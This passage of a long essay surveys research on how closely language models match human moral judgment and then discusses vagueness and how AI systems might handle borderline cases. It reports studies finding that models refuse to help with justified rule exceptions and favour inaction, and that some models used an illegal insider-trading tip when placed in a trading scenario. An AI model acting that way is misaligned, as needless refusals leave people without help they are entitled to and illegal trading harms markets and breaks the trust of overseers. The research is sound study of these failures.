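The public could judge only a sample of cases, because ten yes-or-no features would give 1,024 variations of a single question. The system would have to generalise to the rest by similarity. The experts might also leave out a feature that later proves important, a criticism Shrader-Frechette made of Peterson's case descriptions. And in cases like the woman in bed, people might be making up their minds for the first time, in which case they would be extending the concept of happiness instead of reporting what it already covered.

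## Whether language models match human moral judgment on degrees and exceptions

People judge one another's conduct in much of the text used to train language models, so the models learn from an enormous number of cases. To find out how much of human moral judgment the models pick up, researchers give the same cases to models and people. These experiments can test four abilities: matching people's average ratings, matching the spread of opinion around the average, recognising justified exceptions to a rule, and responding sensibly to rewordings of a case. A model can do well on one of these and badly on the rest.

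### Average ratings

Much of this work responds to *Can AI language models replace human participants* (2023), by Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues. Gray co-developed the theory that harm is the template for immorality. The study used 464 scenarios from five published papers, ranging from mild cases such as yelling at a server to severe ones such as harming another person. According to Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023), the researchers gave 16 other scenarios to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which then rated each of the 464. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings.

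Extreme cases have a large influence on a correlation, so this one could be high even if agreement is not near-perfect. Here is an invented example, on a scale from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral).

| Act | People's average | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Torturing a prisoner for fun | −4 | −4 |
| Telling a friend's secret to her worried parents | −1 | 1 |
| Reporting a colleague's small theft | 1 | −1 |
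| Rescuing a child from a fire | 4 | 4 |

Both sets of ratings average 0, so the correlation is

r = Σxy / √(Σx² Σy²) = (16 − 1 − 1 + 16) / 34 = 0.88

where x is people's rating of an act and y is the model's. The model has reversed both of the verdicts that someone might actually need advice about. But the torture and the rescue add 32 to the top of the fraction, and the two mistakes take away only 2.

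A correlation also ignores how strong the ratings are. If people rated four acts −2, −1, 1 and 2, and a model rated them −4, −2, 2 and 4, the correlation would be 1. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a similar result. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and the later GPT-4o with 940 people on 60 situations. The correlations were high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts more favourably than people did, and bad acts more harshly. One model used only nine scores and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Some of this clumping is expected, since an average over many people can fall anywhere on the scale and a single rater tends to pick round numbers. But the models also gave the same score to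 acts that people rated very differently.

*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 144 scenarios, half of them newly written. A representative sample of 727 people in the United States rated the same scenarios. Correlations with the human ratings ranged from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. GPT-5's mean squared error was 1.00, so it typically missed the human average by about one point on the nine-point scale. Two random halves of the human sample differed by only 0.23 points on average. The open model Qwen-3-32B came closest to people's ratings, with a mean squared error of 0.57, although its correlation was no higher than GPT-5's.

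The models did much worse on 36 survey questions about family and gender roles from 32 countries. The correlation with national averages was 0.60 for GPT-4.1's predictions and 0.50 for those of Meta's Llama 3.3. Differences between countries explain only part of this, because the correlations with worldwide averages were also modest, at 0.68 and 0.52. The survey has no questions as easy as whether torture is wrong, which probably explains some of the rest.

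Other tests collect verdicts instead of ratings. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short moral questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. The questions included whether an act was wrong and whether an excuse was reasonable. Three people also answered each question, and each model matched the majority answer on 88% to 89% of the questions.

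Any two people gave the same answer 88.1% of the time, so they disagreed 11.9% of the time. When three people split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so this rate implies that they split on about 18% of the questions (0.119 divided by two thirds). The overall figure doesn't show whether the models' mismatches, on about 11% of the questions, were all among these disputed ones or included plain mistakes about clear cases.

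### The spread of opinion

An act can get a slightly negative average rating because nearly everyone finds it slightly wrong, or because people disagree strongly. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, asked people to rate someone who campaigns to release rightfully convicted prisoners. The ratings averaged −1.35 with a standard deviation of 2.93, which is possible only if a fair number of people approved. GPT-4o-mini rated the same case ten times, and its ratings averaged 3.81 with a standard deviation of 0.07.

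Many studies have found that models' answers vary too little. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, used GPT-3.5 to repeat 14 psychology studies. They could not analyse six of them because the model gave almost the same answer on every run, as if each question had one correct answer.

But asking one model many times is more like asking one person many times than like asking a crowd. A better human comparison would be McCloskey and Glucksberg's experiment, in which the same people sorted the same items twice. A researcher can test what a model has learned about disagreement between people by asking it to predict that disagreement.

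Dillion and colleagues asked each model to rate a scenario 500 times, and separately to estimate how people's ratings would be distributed. The direct estimates were generally closer to the real distributions. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation correlated at 0.53 with the true values, so it only partly predicted which cases people disagree about. It also reported less confidence in its own rating where people disagreed more (a correlation of −0.44), so a user could take low confidence as a hint that a case is contested. But its confidence was unrelated to how far its rating was from the human average (−0.02), so high confidence wasn't a sign that the model had matched that average.

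Models also seem to follow the majority too closely when they give advice. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on detailed real-life dilemmas. The models agreed with people where there was a strong consensus, but did not reproduce the variety of opinion where people were divided. They mostly appealed to the same values as people, but relied too heavily on a few of them. Prompting the models to consider a wider range of values reduced this gap substantially.

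Models can also share people's preferences but apply them too rigidly. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Like people, the models broadly favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but their choices were more uncompromising. Later models have not always come closer to people's preferences. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* measured the distance between models' preferences and people's across nine kinds of choice. The distance was 0.6 for the closest version of GPT-4 and 0.9 to 1.0 for most of the newer GPT-4o and o1 models.

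### Justified exceptions

In *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), Zhijing Jin and colleagues tested whether models recognise when people think it is acceptable to break a rule. They built 148 short cases around three rules: don't jump a queue, don't damage other people's property, and don't make a big splash when jumping into the pool. The cases varied the circumstances, such as why someone wanted to break the rule and who would be affected. People judged whether breaking the rule was acceptable in each case.

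Judgments about these cases depend on what the rule is for. A customer who goes to the front of a queue to order lunch delays everyone waiting, but one who only picks up a forgotten spoon delays nobody. If a prototype of wrongness gives queue-jumping a fixed weight, it would need another feature, such as "defeats the purpose of the queue", to separate the two cases, just as the prototype of a fair division needed "pay matches work".

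Jin and colleagues had a model answer a series of questions about the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose before giving its verdict. Its verdicts predicted people's judgments better than those from ordinary prompts, but only by about six percentage points on a standard measure of accuracy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the method as bringing the structure of human reasoning into the prompt, but the improvement doesn't show that the model reasoned as people do.

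Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, instead relied on examples, training a model called Delphi on about 1.75 million human moral judgments, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, a report on an early version, gives an example of the model's sensitivity to context. Delphi rated ignoring a phone call from one's boss as bad, even "during workdays", but as justifiable if one is in a meeting.

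Delphi did less well with acts that might be illegal. The researchers said, for instance, that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light, though many people would excuse it in an emergency. Delphi would need to distinguish reasons that excuse an act from reasons that don't, and the high overall agreement doesn't show that it did. According to Schröder and colleagues, the published study found that Delphi clearly outperformed general models such as GPT-4 but had also picked up biases from its training data.

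*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) uses cases where the text of a rule conflicts with its purpose. In one, a rule forbids shoes in an apartment to keep the floor clean, and a visitor walks in wearing brand-new shoes. Earlier research of this kind had found very high correlations between people's and models' judgments about whether someone had broken the rule, but repeated answers from a model varied less than answers from different people.

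Models may also miss justified exceptions that require someone to act, because they lean towards inaction. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models, including versions of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. Some dilemmas set a moral rule against the option with better consequences. People tend to judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful failures to act, and this omission bias was stronger in the models, which usually endorsed inaction. In dilemmas that set self-interest against the good of a group, the models were more altruistic than people.

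*Blind Refusal* (2026) studies how language models respond to requests for help breaking rules. In one case, a staff member uses an alarmed emergency exit during a fire drill because the designated route for a wheelchair user is blocked. Most people would probably accept this, since whoever wrote the rule hadn't thought of the situation. The paper finds that models refuse to help people get around rules even when the rules are unjust or absurd. These refusals are poor evidence of the models' moral judgments, though, because a model might call an exception justified if asked and still decline to help with it.

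### Reworded cases

Rewording a case can test whether a model's verdict changes when the facts change, or whether it stays the same when they don't.

Schröder and colleagues tested how models respond to changed facts. They changed a few words in each of 30 scenarios from the 2023 study to alter its meaning. They compared ratings from 374 Americans with those from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 further trained on data from psychology experiments. The table shows the average ratings for four of the scenarios before and after the change.

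| Act | Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release convicted prisoners | "wrongfully" to "rightfully" convicted | 2.60 to −1.35 | 3.86 to 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard | to "shame" him to "shave" him | −2.94 to 0.48 | −3.90 to −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill animals | "stray cats" to "rats" | −2.78 to 1.24 | −3.96 to −1.59 |
| Rescuing an injured kitten from a tree | a tree from an injured kitten | 3.05 to 0.80 | 3.78 to 3.61 |

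Correlations between people's and models' ratings were 0.97 to 0.99 for the original scenarios and 0.46 to 0.64 for the changed ones. People's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42 and Centaur's by 1.25. Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise by similarity of wording instead of meaning. A model that treats "shame" and "shave" as nearly the same will apply its judgment of one to the other. If Schröder and colleagues are right, the models lack the human-like similarities that helped Wynn and colleagues' programs learn values.

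Dillion and colleagues reply that many of the changed scenarios are confusing, such as the one about rescuing a tree from a kitten. People did rate them as more confusing than the scenarios Dillion and colleagues wrote themselves (2.70 against 1.58). Across the four models in the 2026 study, ratings were 1.08 points further from people's for the changed scenarios than for the originals. Adjusting for confusion reduced this gap to 0.63. Also adjusting for how much people disagreed reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant.

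The reply is partly convincing, because confused people don't provide a good standard. But with only 30 pairs of scenarios, the confidence interval runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so a gap of 0.44 could easily be real. Allowing for disagreement also removes some of the evidence that matters most here, since people disagree about cases that are clear but morally difficult. Confusion can't be the main explanation for the prisoner case, because the idea of releasing guilty people is easy to understand.

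Dillion and colleagues' own new scenarios are better evidence that the models match human judgment. These scenarios also changed the meaning of the originals, and the models' ratings still correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.95. But the changes were to how much an act helps or harms, how vulnerable the affected person is, and whether the agent acts intentionally, which are close to the features of Gray's harm template. The models may therefore handle changes in harm well and still have trouble with a case like a broken promise that the other person no longer cares about.

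Models are also sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling the options in moral dilemmas from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. They argue that this undermines earlier conclusions about models' moral preferences.

In a second study with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, whatever the phrasing. People showed no such tendency. If someone asks "Should I stay with my sick father?" and later "Should I leave my sick father?", a model with this tendency could answer "no" both times, advising them first to leave and then to stay.

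Models' verdicts also depend on who tells the story. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen (2026) analysed 129,156 judgments by GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B on personal disputes from Reddit. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict survived superficial changes but flipped when the point of view changed. Verdicts were least stable where nobody was to blame. Some of this sensitivity may be reasonable, because narrators may leave things out, and people might be sensitive to point of view too.

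Greater consistency doesn't guarantee better judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained a model to argue more decisively about moral questions. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous cases before the training and 6.6% afterward. But when the model was given each side's account of a dispute in turn, it still sided with whoever was telling the story about 44% of the time, almost as often as before. Showing four well-chosen examples to a model without this training lowered that rate to 26.8%, but the model then called 32 of 587 clear cases impossible to resolve, up from 5.

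### Typicality

None of these experiments shows whether models judge typicality as people do. An act can be seriously wrong without being a typical example of wrongdoing. Many of the Beijing students in Buchtel and colleagues' study, for instance, condemned killing but preferred not to call it *bu daode*.

Researchers have compared models' typicality judgments with people's on subjects other than values. *Hey, guess what* (2026) tested 28 configurations of language models on everyday events, such as an employee thanking her boss. Most agreed poorly with people about which events are typical in a given context. Only GPT-5.4, when reasoning step by step, reached a kappa above 0.4 for both typical events (0.43) and atypical ones (0.51).

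The results for everyday categories are a little better. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) used ratings from the classic experiments, including Rosch's for 552 items. It found that models form much the same broad categories as people but capture finer differences, such as typicality, less well. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) reports that earlier studies had found only moderate correlations between models' and people's typicality ratings. Its own test, on categories in Italian, found that models picked the more typical of two members more reliably when people's answers put the two far apart in typicality. Llama 3.1's accuracy was almost 20% higher for these pairs than for close ones.

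A good test for moral concepts would be to give current models the 30 items that Pölzler and Hannikainen used for basic needs, from water to religion. Researchers would ask separately how typical each item is and whether it is a basic need, then vary the wording. If a model placed freedom and love between water and entertainment, roughly where people put them, that would be better evidence about graded concepts than another high correlation with human ratings across acts as different as murder and rescue.

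### What a match would show

A model could reproduce every human gradation without using prototypes. A table of people's average ratings would match them perfectly without containing any concept, and a language model could resemble such a table more than it appears to if its training data included the published scenarios. A model could also have learned a rule with a vague condition, which could explain its graded judgments as well as people's ratings of basic needs.

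Studies of models' internal representations have not yet settled this question. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) averaged the lists of numbers that represent everyday objects in a language model to make a prototype for each category. Sorting the objects by their similarity to these prototypes was correct about 91% of the time, better than a method based on exemplars. This shows that the representations contain enough information to sort objects by prototypes. But the researchers did the averaging and sorting themselves, so the model may categorize objects in some other way.

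Models can also reach the same verdicts as people for different reasons. Machidon and colleagues asked people and models to choose which principles made an act wrong, from a list of ten that included harm, honesty and keeping promises. They measured overlap as the number of principles two annotators both chose, divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If one chose harm and honesty and the other chose only harm, the overlap would be 0.5. Overlap averaged 0.35 between people and models, and 0.69 among the three leading models.

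Machidon and colleagues see this as evidence that agreement on verdicts hides a difference in moral grounds. But the difference is smaller than it looks, because two people overlapped by only 0.42 on average. The main difference seems to be that the models resemble one another much more than people do. Machidon and colleagues also acknowledge that the reasons the models give may have little to do with how they reached their verdicts.

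A model that judges as people do may still not act on its judgment. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measures this by asking a model what someone should do in a situation, then putting the model in that situation and recording what it does. The paper finds that the gap between judgment and action depends on post-training, the stage at which developers shape how a model behaves. It also cites earlier research in which models were better at answering questions about privacy than at respecting privacy when they acted.

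*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reworded a well-known scenario in which a model trades shares and receives an illegal tip. Four models sometimes used the tip, and small changes to the scenario greatly affected how often they did. The rate varied by 48.7 percentage points for Qwen3 235B, which was one of the less sensitive of the four. Other models never used the tip, but this may be because they had learned to recognise the published scenario. Asking models only whether insider trading is wrong would not reveal these differences in behaviour.

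Despite these problems, most researchers have focused on models' verdicts. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that the papers mainly examined whether models match human judgments of carefully chosen cases.

This is worth measuring for some purposes. A website moderator who wants to predict which comments most readers will find cruel doesn't need to know whether the model uses prototypes, and neither does a psychologist who wants to find badly written questions before paying people to answer them. GPT-5's predictions of which scenarios people would find confusing correlated at 0.81 with people's own ratings, which is high enough to be useful.

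Schröder and colleagues cite the objection that researchers would have to check a model's answers against human data, and could then just use the human data. This is a strong objection to replacing participants in a new experiment, where the point is to learn something unexpected, but it is weaker for routine work. The website could have people rate 500 comments, check the model against their ratings, and use it for the next million, provided that the new comments are similar to the rated ones and that someone repeats the check as the comments change. It should also check the model separately on comments that people disagree about, because a model could get nearly all of these wrong without much effect on the overall correlation.

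An assistant that gives advice needs more than this, because people usually ask about cases like the friend's secret or the sick father rather than whether torture is wrong. In those cases, average agreement is least informative and a change of wording is most likely to change the answer. If the assistant can also act for people, its developers need to test its actions as well as its answers.

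## What to do with borderline cases

People often ask for advice about cases with no obvious answer. A case can lack one for several reasons, and an AI system that treated all these cases alike would make avoidable mistakes.

In a borderline case, the concept neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. A guest who politely calls a dismal party terrific is probably a borderline liar. An unusual case may still be a clear one. A penguin is clearly a bird, and turning back a car's mileage counter before selling it is clearly dishonest, though both are atypical examples. People can disagree about a case that neither side finds borderline. A vegetarian may be certain that killing a pig for food is wrong, while a farmer is just as certain that it isn't.

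Other cases are unclear because nobody foresaw them. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size, and asked whether we would still call it a cat. He used the term "open texture" for the way concepts leave such cases unsettled. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as having open texture if there could be something for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether it applies. "Mother" is a real example. People could once assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Suppose a man believes he must care for his mother in her old age, but one woman produced the egg, another carried him and a third brought him up. His principle wasn't designed to determine which of them he must care for.

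According to Shapiro and Roberts, a community can decide such cases, let the word take on more than one sense, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". New terms would help the man describe his situation, but he would still have to work out whom he should look after.

Waismann thought more accurate rules could remedy vagueness but not open texture, because nobody can foresee every gap. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used "open texture" for more ordinary cases. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but roller skates share only some of a car's features. Zeifert (2020), in *Rethinking Hart*, considers the difference between Waismann's cases and Hart's a matter of degree, and sees Hart's idea as anticipating prototype theory. The difference still matters in practice, because a developer can ask people about roller skates before releasing a system but can't ask about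 something nobody has thought of.

### Asking the same people twice

Asking the same question twice can help distinguish borderline cases from clear ones that people disagree about. In *Natural categories* (1978), McCloskey and Glucksberg had 30 students sort items twice. The students agreed both times that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but often changed their answers about items such as bookends.

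The vegetarian and the farmer would presumably give the same answers a month later, but someone unsure about the polite guest might not. A developer who collects only one answer per person can't see this difference. A changed answer doesn't prove that the person was unsure, though, since people also change their answers through carelessness or because they have learned something.

More information can settle some borderline cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* calls relative borderline cases. For example, a mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index. Likewise, an assistant that is unsure whether a remark was cruel should first find out what the speaker knew and meant. In an absolute borderline case, no inquiry would settle the matter, so it is harder to decide what the assistant should do.

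### Three accounts of vagueness

Philosophers disagree about what makes a case borderline. *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* (Schoenfield 2016) gives an example that helps to compare their views. Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and it is unclear whether he may look away for 30 seconds.

The example leads to a sorites paradox. If Darryl may look away for some number of seconds, surely one more second can't make it wrong. But starting from one second and repeating this step 299 times implies that he may look away for five minutes.

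One response is that truth comes in degrees between 0 and 1. As the seconds pass, "this is wrong" becomes slightly truer, so each step in the argument is almost true but the small errors add up. Suppose the claim is true to degree 0.5 at 30 seconds. The degree of "not A" is usually taken to be 1 minus the degree of A, and "A and B" has the lower of the two degrees, as in the fuzzy-logic rule for "red apple". "This is wrong and not wrong" therefore comes out half true:

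min(0.5, 1 − 0.5) = 0.5

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, describes a blob on the border between pink and red that is also borderline small. He argues that "the blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing can be both, while "the blob is pink and small" is borderline. If each part is true to degree 0.5, a rule that calculates the degree of an "and" sentence only from the degrees of its parts gives both sentences the same degree.

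Changing the rule for "and" doesn't remove the difficulty. One alternative gives "A and B" the degree max(0, a + b − 1), where a and b are the degrees of A and B. This makes "wrong and not wrong" false, as Fine wants, but also "pink and small". It even gives "this is wrong and this is wrong" a degree of 0, although "this is wrong" has a degree of 0.5.

Defenders of degrees can question whether the contradiction should be false. In experiments that Sam Alxatib and Francis Jeffry Pelletier published in 2011, many people accepted that a man of middling height was "tall and not tall". But they may have meant that he was tall in one way and not in another, or just that he was a borderline case.

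Fine prefers an account, now known as supervaluation, on which a vague claim is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose the longest permissible glance could reasonably be any whole number of seconds from 20 to 40. Looking away for 10 seconds is permissible on all 21 cutoffs, so it is permissible. Looking away for 30 seconds is wrong on the ten cutoffs from 20 to 29 and permissible on the other eleven, so the claim that it is wrong is neither true nor false. But the claim that it is both wrong and not wrong is false on every cutoff, so it is false.

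Supervaluation also has the odd consequence that "there is an exact second at which looking away becomes wrong" is true, because every acceptable cutoff is a sharp line. Yet it is not true of any particular second that looking away becomes wrong then.

On the epistemic view, one particular second marks the line, but we can't know which. For ordinary words, the usual explanation is that where the line falls depends on tiny facts about how people use them. The table compares what the three accounts imply about looking away for 30 seconds.

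| Claim | Degrees of truth | Supervaluation | Epistemic view |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is wrong | Half true | Neither true nor false | True or false, but we can't know which |
| It is wrong and not wrong | Half true | False | False |
| It is wrong or not wrong | Half true | True | True |

Dougherty, in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, reports two objections to the epistemic view of moral vagueness. First, the view implies that a tiny difference can separate a permissible killing from an impermissible one, which may make permissibility seem less important than we thought. Second, some philosophers hold that moral facts must be knowable if they are to guide action. This objection seems weaker, because people often have to act without knowing morally relevant facts, such as whether a medicine will help. Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, defends the epistemic view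 against several recent arguments.

### Can a survey settle a moral question?

Schoenfield thinks moral vagueness differs from the vagueness of a word like "red". The breeder of the apple Kidd's Orange Red couldn't decide whether it was red or orange, and nobody worries about the question. But a couple may agonise over whether an abortion at 150 days is permissible. Schoenfield imagines a linguistic anthropologist who brings them survey data on how their community uses the word "permissible". If the word's vagueness lay only in language, and its meaning shifted with small changes in use, the couple could settle their question by studying the data overnight, which seems absurd.

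She concludes only that if moral facts are part of the basic structure of the world, independent of how we think about them, and some moral questions are vague, then the vagueness is in the world and not just in our words or our knowledge.

In *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, Sud (2019) replies that a moral word can be vague even if small changes in how people use it don't change its meaning. On the theory he uses, "wrong" gets its meaning from its role in practical reasoning, such as guiding blame. A community that used the word slightly more leniently but for the same purpose would still mean what we mean by it. The word could still be vague if it were unsettled which of many precise properties it picks out. Sud admits that people who believe in moral facts may not like having to accept so many precise moral properties. *Moral realism and semantic accounts of moral vagueness* (2019)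 objects that Schoenfield assumes the survey data could settle the question.

The anthropologist's survey resembles the data developers collect from raters. If Schoenfield is right about the survey, more ratings would show more precisely how people use "wrong" but wouldn't settle a borderline moral question. Ratings could still be evidence, since other people may have noticed something the couple missed. A developer who only wants a system to follow people's shared concept of wrongness, whatever the moral facts are, has more reason to rely on a survey.

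### Vague, or on a par?

Some choices are hard even when each option is clearly permissible. The woman who must choose between a better job abroad and staying near her sick father may find that neither option seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary would make the job the better option, but it probably wouldn't settle the matter for her.

In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that such options are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. On her account, more information won't necessarily make the choice easier, because the difficulty doesn't come from ignorance.

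One of Chang's arguments for parity starts with a terrible job abroad, which is comparable with staying because it is clearly worse. If the job is improved a little at a time, no single small improvement seems able to make the two options incomparable, so the good job must be comparable with staying too. If it is neither better nor worse nor equal, there must be a fourth relation. Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that this argument depends on the vagueness of "comparable". Chang's argument does look much like the argument that one more second can't make Darryl's inattention wrong.

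John Broome argued in 1997 that choices like the woman's are vague. Suppose the salary rises gradually until going is clearly better. If there is a range of salaries at which the options are on a par, its upper edge seems vague. Near that edge, it is unclear whether going is better, but clearly false that staying is better. Broome holds that if going has some claim to be better and staying has none, then going is better, which contradicts the assumption that this was unclear. So the range must either have sharp edges, which is hard to believe, or be vague throughout. Critics reply that an option can have the stronger claim to be better without being better.

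Chang's main reply is that people may settle a vague case arbitrarily, whereas tossing a coin to decide about a sick father seems inappropriate. This is a good reason to distinguish the woman's choice from the question of whether a man is bald, but a weaker reason to distinguish it from moral vagueness, because a coin toss would be just as inappropriate for Schoenfield's couple.

### Four policies

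A system that has gathered the available facts and still faces a borderline case could set a cutoff, take the cautious option, act according to how well the case fits the category, or defer to a person.

Drawing a line fits supervaluation best, because if several cutoffs are acceptable, a developer can choose one without contradicting anything that was already true. For example, a childcare service could tell its staff never to look away for more than 20 seconds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry suggests judging such lines by their simplicity, usefulness and how well they preserve ordinary use. On the epistemic view, the chosen line would almost certainly differ from the real one, but it could still be worth having because staff can remember it. The danger is that people forget somebody chose the line and start to treat looking away for 21 seconds as a serious wrong.

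The epistemic view supports caution most directly, because it implies that there is a real line that someone could cross by accident. Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to tell a girl's parents her secret, and puts the probability that telling them would be wrong at 0.4. If telling them does 100 units of harm when it is wrong and 20 units of good when it isn't, the expected result is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 100 = −28, so the assistant should keep quiet. But there isn't always a cautious option. A social worker who is unsure whether to take a child into care could do serious harm either way. Doing nothing can look cautious when it isn't, which matters because language models already tend to favour inaction in moral dilemmas.

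Responding in proportion to a degree makes most sense if truth comes in degrees. Dougherty describes a man, Jones, who has some but not all of the capacities typical of a morally responsible person, such as rationality and self-governance. If Jones is responsible to degree 0.5, a court might reasonably give him half the usual sentence. On the epistemic view, he is either responsible or not, so half the usual sentence is certain to be too much or too little, though it may be the best compromise. Many decisions also allow no intermediate option, such as whether to remove a child from a home.

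A developer who rejects degrees of truth could still calculate the share of acceptable cutoffs on which an act is wrong, much as overlapping regions around several model cases yield a degree. For Darryl's 30 seconds, the share is 10/21, or 0.48. But this number depends on which cutoffs the developer accepts and on counting them equally, which supervaluation doesn't require.

The strongest argument for deferring to a person comes from parity. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, people can commit to one and so give themselves new reasons to prefer it. In her 2024 essay "Human in the Loop!", she argues that AI systems should recognise hard choices and leave them to people. If Chang is right, an assistant that correctly predicted the woman's choice still couldn't make it for her, because the reasons would come from her own commitment.

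The other accounts give weaker reasons to defer to a person. On the epistemic view, neither a person nor a machine can know where the line is. On supervaluationism, there is nothing further to know, though people, unlike a machine, may have the authority to draw a line. Deferring also takes time, and the person may answer differently next month. It is still the best policy for cases that nobody foresaw, because the machine has no past judgments to rely on and people may need to revise the concept itself.

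All four policies require the system to recognise a borderline case, and "borderline" is itself vague. An assistant that defers whenever its confidence is below 80% will treat two nearly identical questions differently if its confidence is 79% on one and 81% on the other. A gradual response would reduce this problem. The assistant could mention a doubt at 90%, explain both sides at 80% and ask the person to decide at 60%. This works only if its confidence is a good guide to which cases are unclear.

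### Learning from raters who disagree

As with the question about spitting in the street, a system that learns only the majority's answer can't show that some people disagreed. The alternative is to train on the whole distribution of answers. A common measure of error is

loss = −Σ p_k log q_k

where p_k is the share of raters who chose answer k and q_k is the probability the system gives it. The loss is lowest when the two match. If 55 of 100 people call a comment cruel, training on the majority label therefore pushes the system towards a probability of 1 that it is cruel, and training on the distribution pushes it towards 0.55.

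In 2019, Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected about 50 human judgments for each of 10,000 small pictures and trained image classifiers on the distribution of judgments for each picture. These classifiers performed better on unfamiliar kinds of pictures and were harder to fool deliberately than classifiers trained on single labels. Pictures usually have a correct label, however, so this is only indirect evidence about values.

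In a 2022 study of more subjective judgments, including whether a text is hateful, Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained a model to predict each rater's answer separately. Across seven tasks, it predicted the majority answer as well as or better than models trained only on that answer, and its uncertainty correlated more closely with disagreement among raters.

Judging a system by its agreement with the majority can hide how many people it gets wrong. In 2021, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues estimated how often raters would contradict themselves, removed that inconsistency, and compared a classifier of toxic comments with each rater's stable opinion. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.95 against the majority but only 0.73 against these individual opinions, so much of the disagreement was between people with settled views.

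Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning the following year. A model learns to predict how each rater would judge a comment. The developer then specifies the make-up of a jury, for instance that half of its twelve members should be women. The system draws many juries from the raters, predicts their verdicts and reports the median verdict. When practitioners chose their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed.

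A jury makes explicit whose judgment counts, whereas with majority labels that depends on who happened to do the rating. But making the choice explicit doesn't justify it. The predictions may also be poor for groups with few raters, and a developer could keep adjusting the jury until it gave the desired verdicts.

Researchers have since found similar problems in the training of language models. In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that standard preference learning implicitly combines people's conflicting preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. They proposed that reward models estimate a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. In 2024, Michael Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models failed to distinguish responses that all raters preferred from responses that only a majority did.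 Jingwei Ni and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models were poor at predicting how much raters would disagree. Training models to reason through problems with checkable answers made them worse at this, though it generally improved their performance on other tasks.

A perfect prediction of the distribution would still not explain why people disagree. Suppose raters split evenly over both the pig and the polite guest. When asked again, nearly all give the same answer about the pig, but a third change their minds about the guest. A jury of farmers would reverse a vegetarian jury's verdict on the pig, so the developer has to justify the choice of jury. For the guest, changing the jury might make little difference, and an assistant could reasonably say the case is borderline.

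## Whether a definition of human values was ever needed

If developers had a definition of human values that let them judge every act correctly, they would not need to choose juries and policies for borderline cases. People have hoped for such definitions since at least Socrates, who in many of Plato's dialogues asks people to define virtues they think they understand.

### Socrates and the demand for a definition

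In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks Cephalus whether justice is simply telling the truth and paying one's debts. If a friend leaves his weapons with you while he is sane and asks for them back after he has gone mad, nobody thinks you should return them, so the definition fails.

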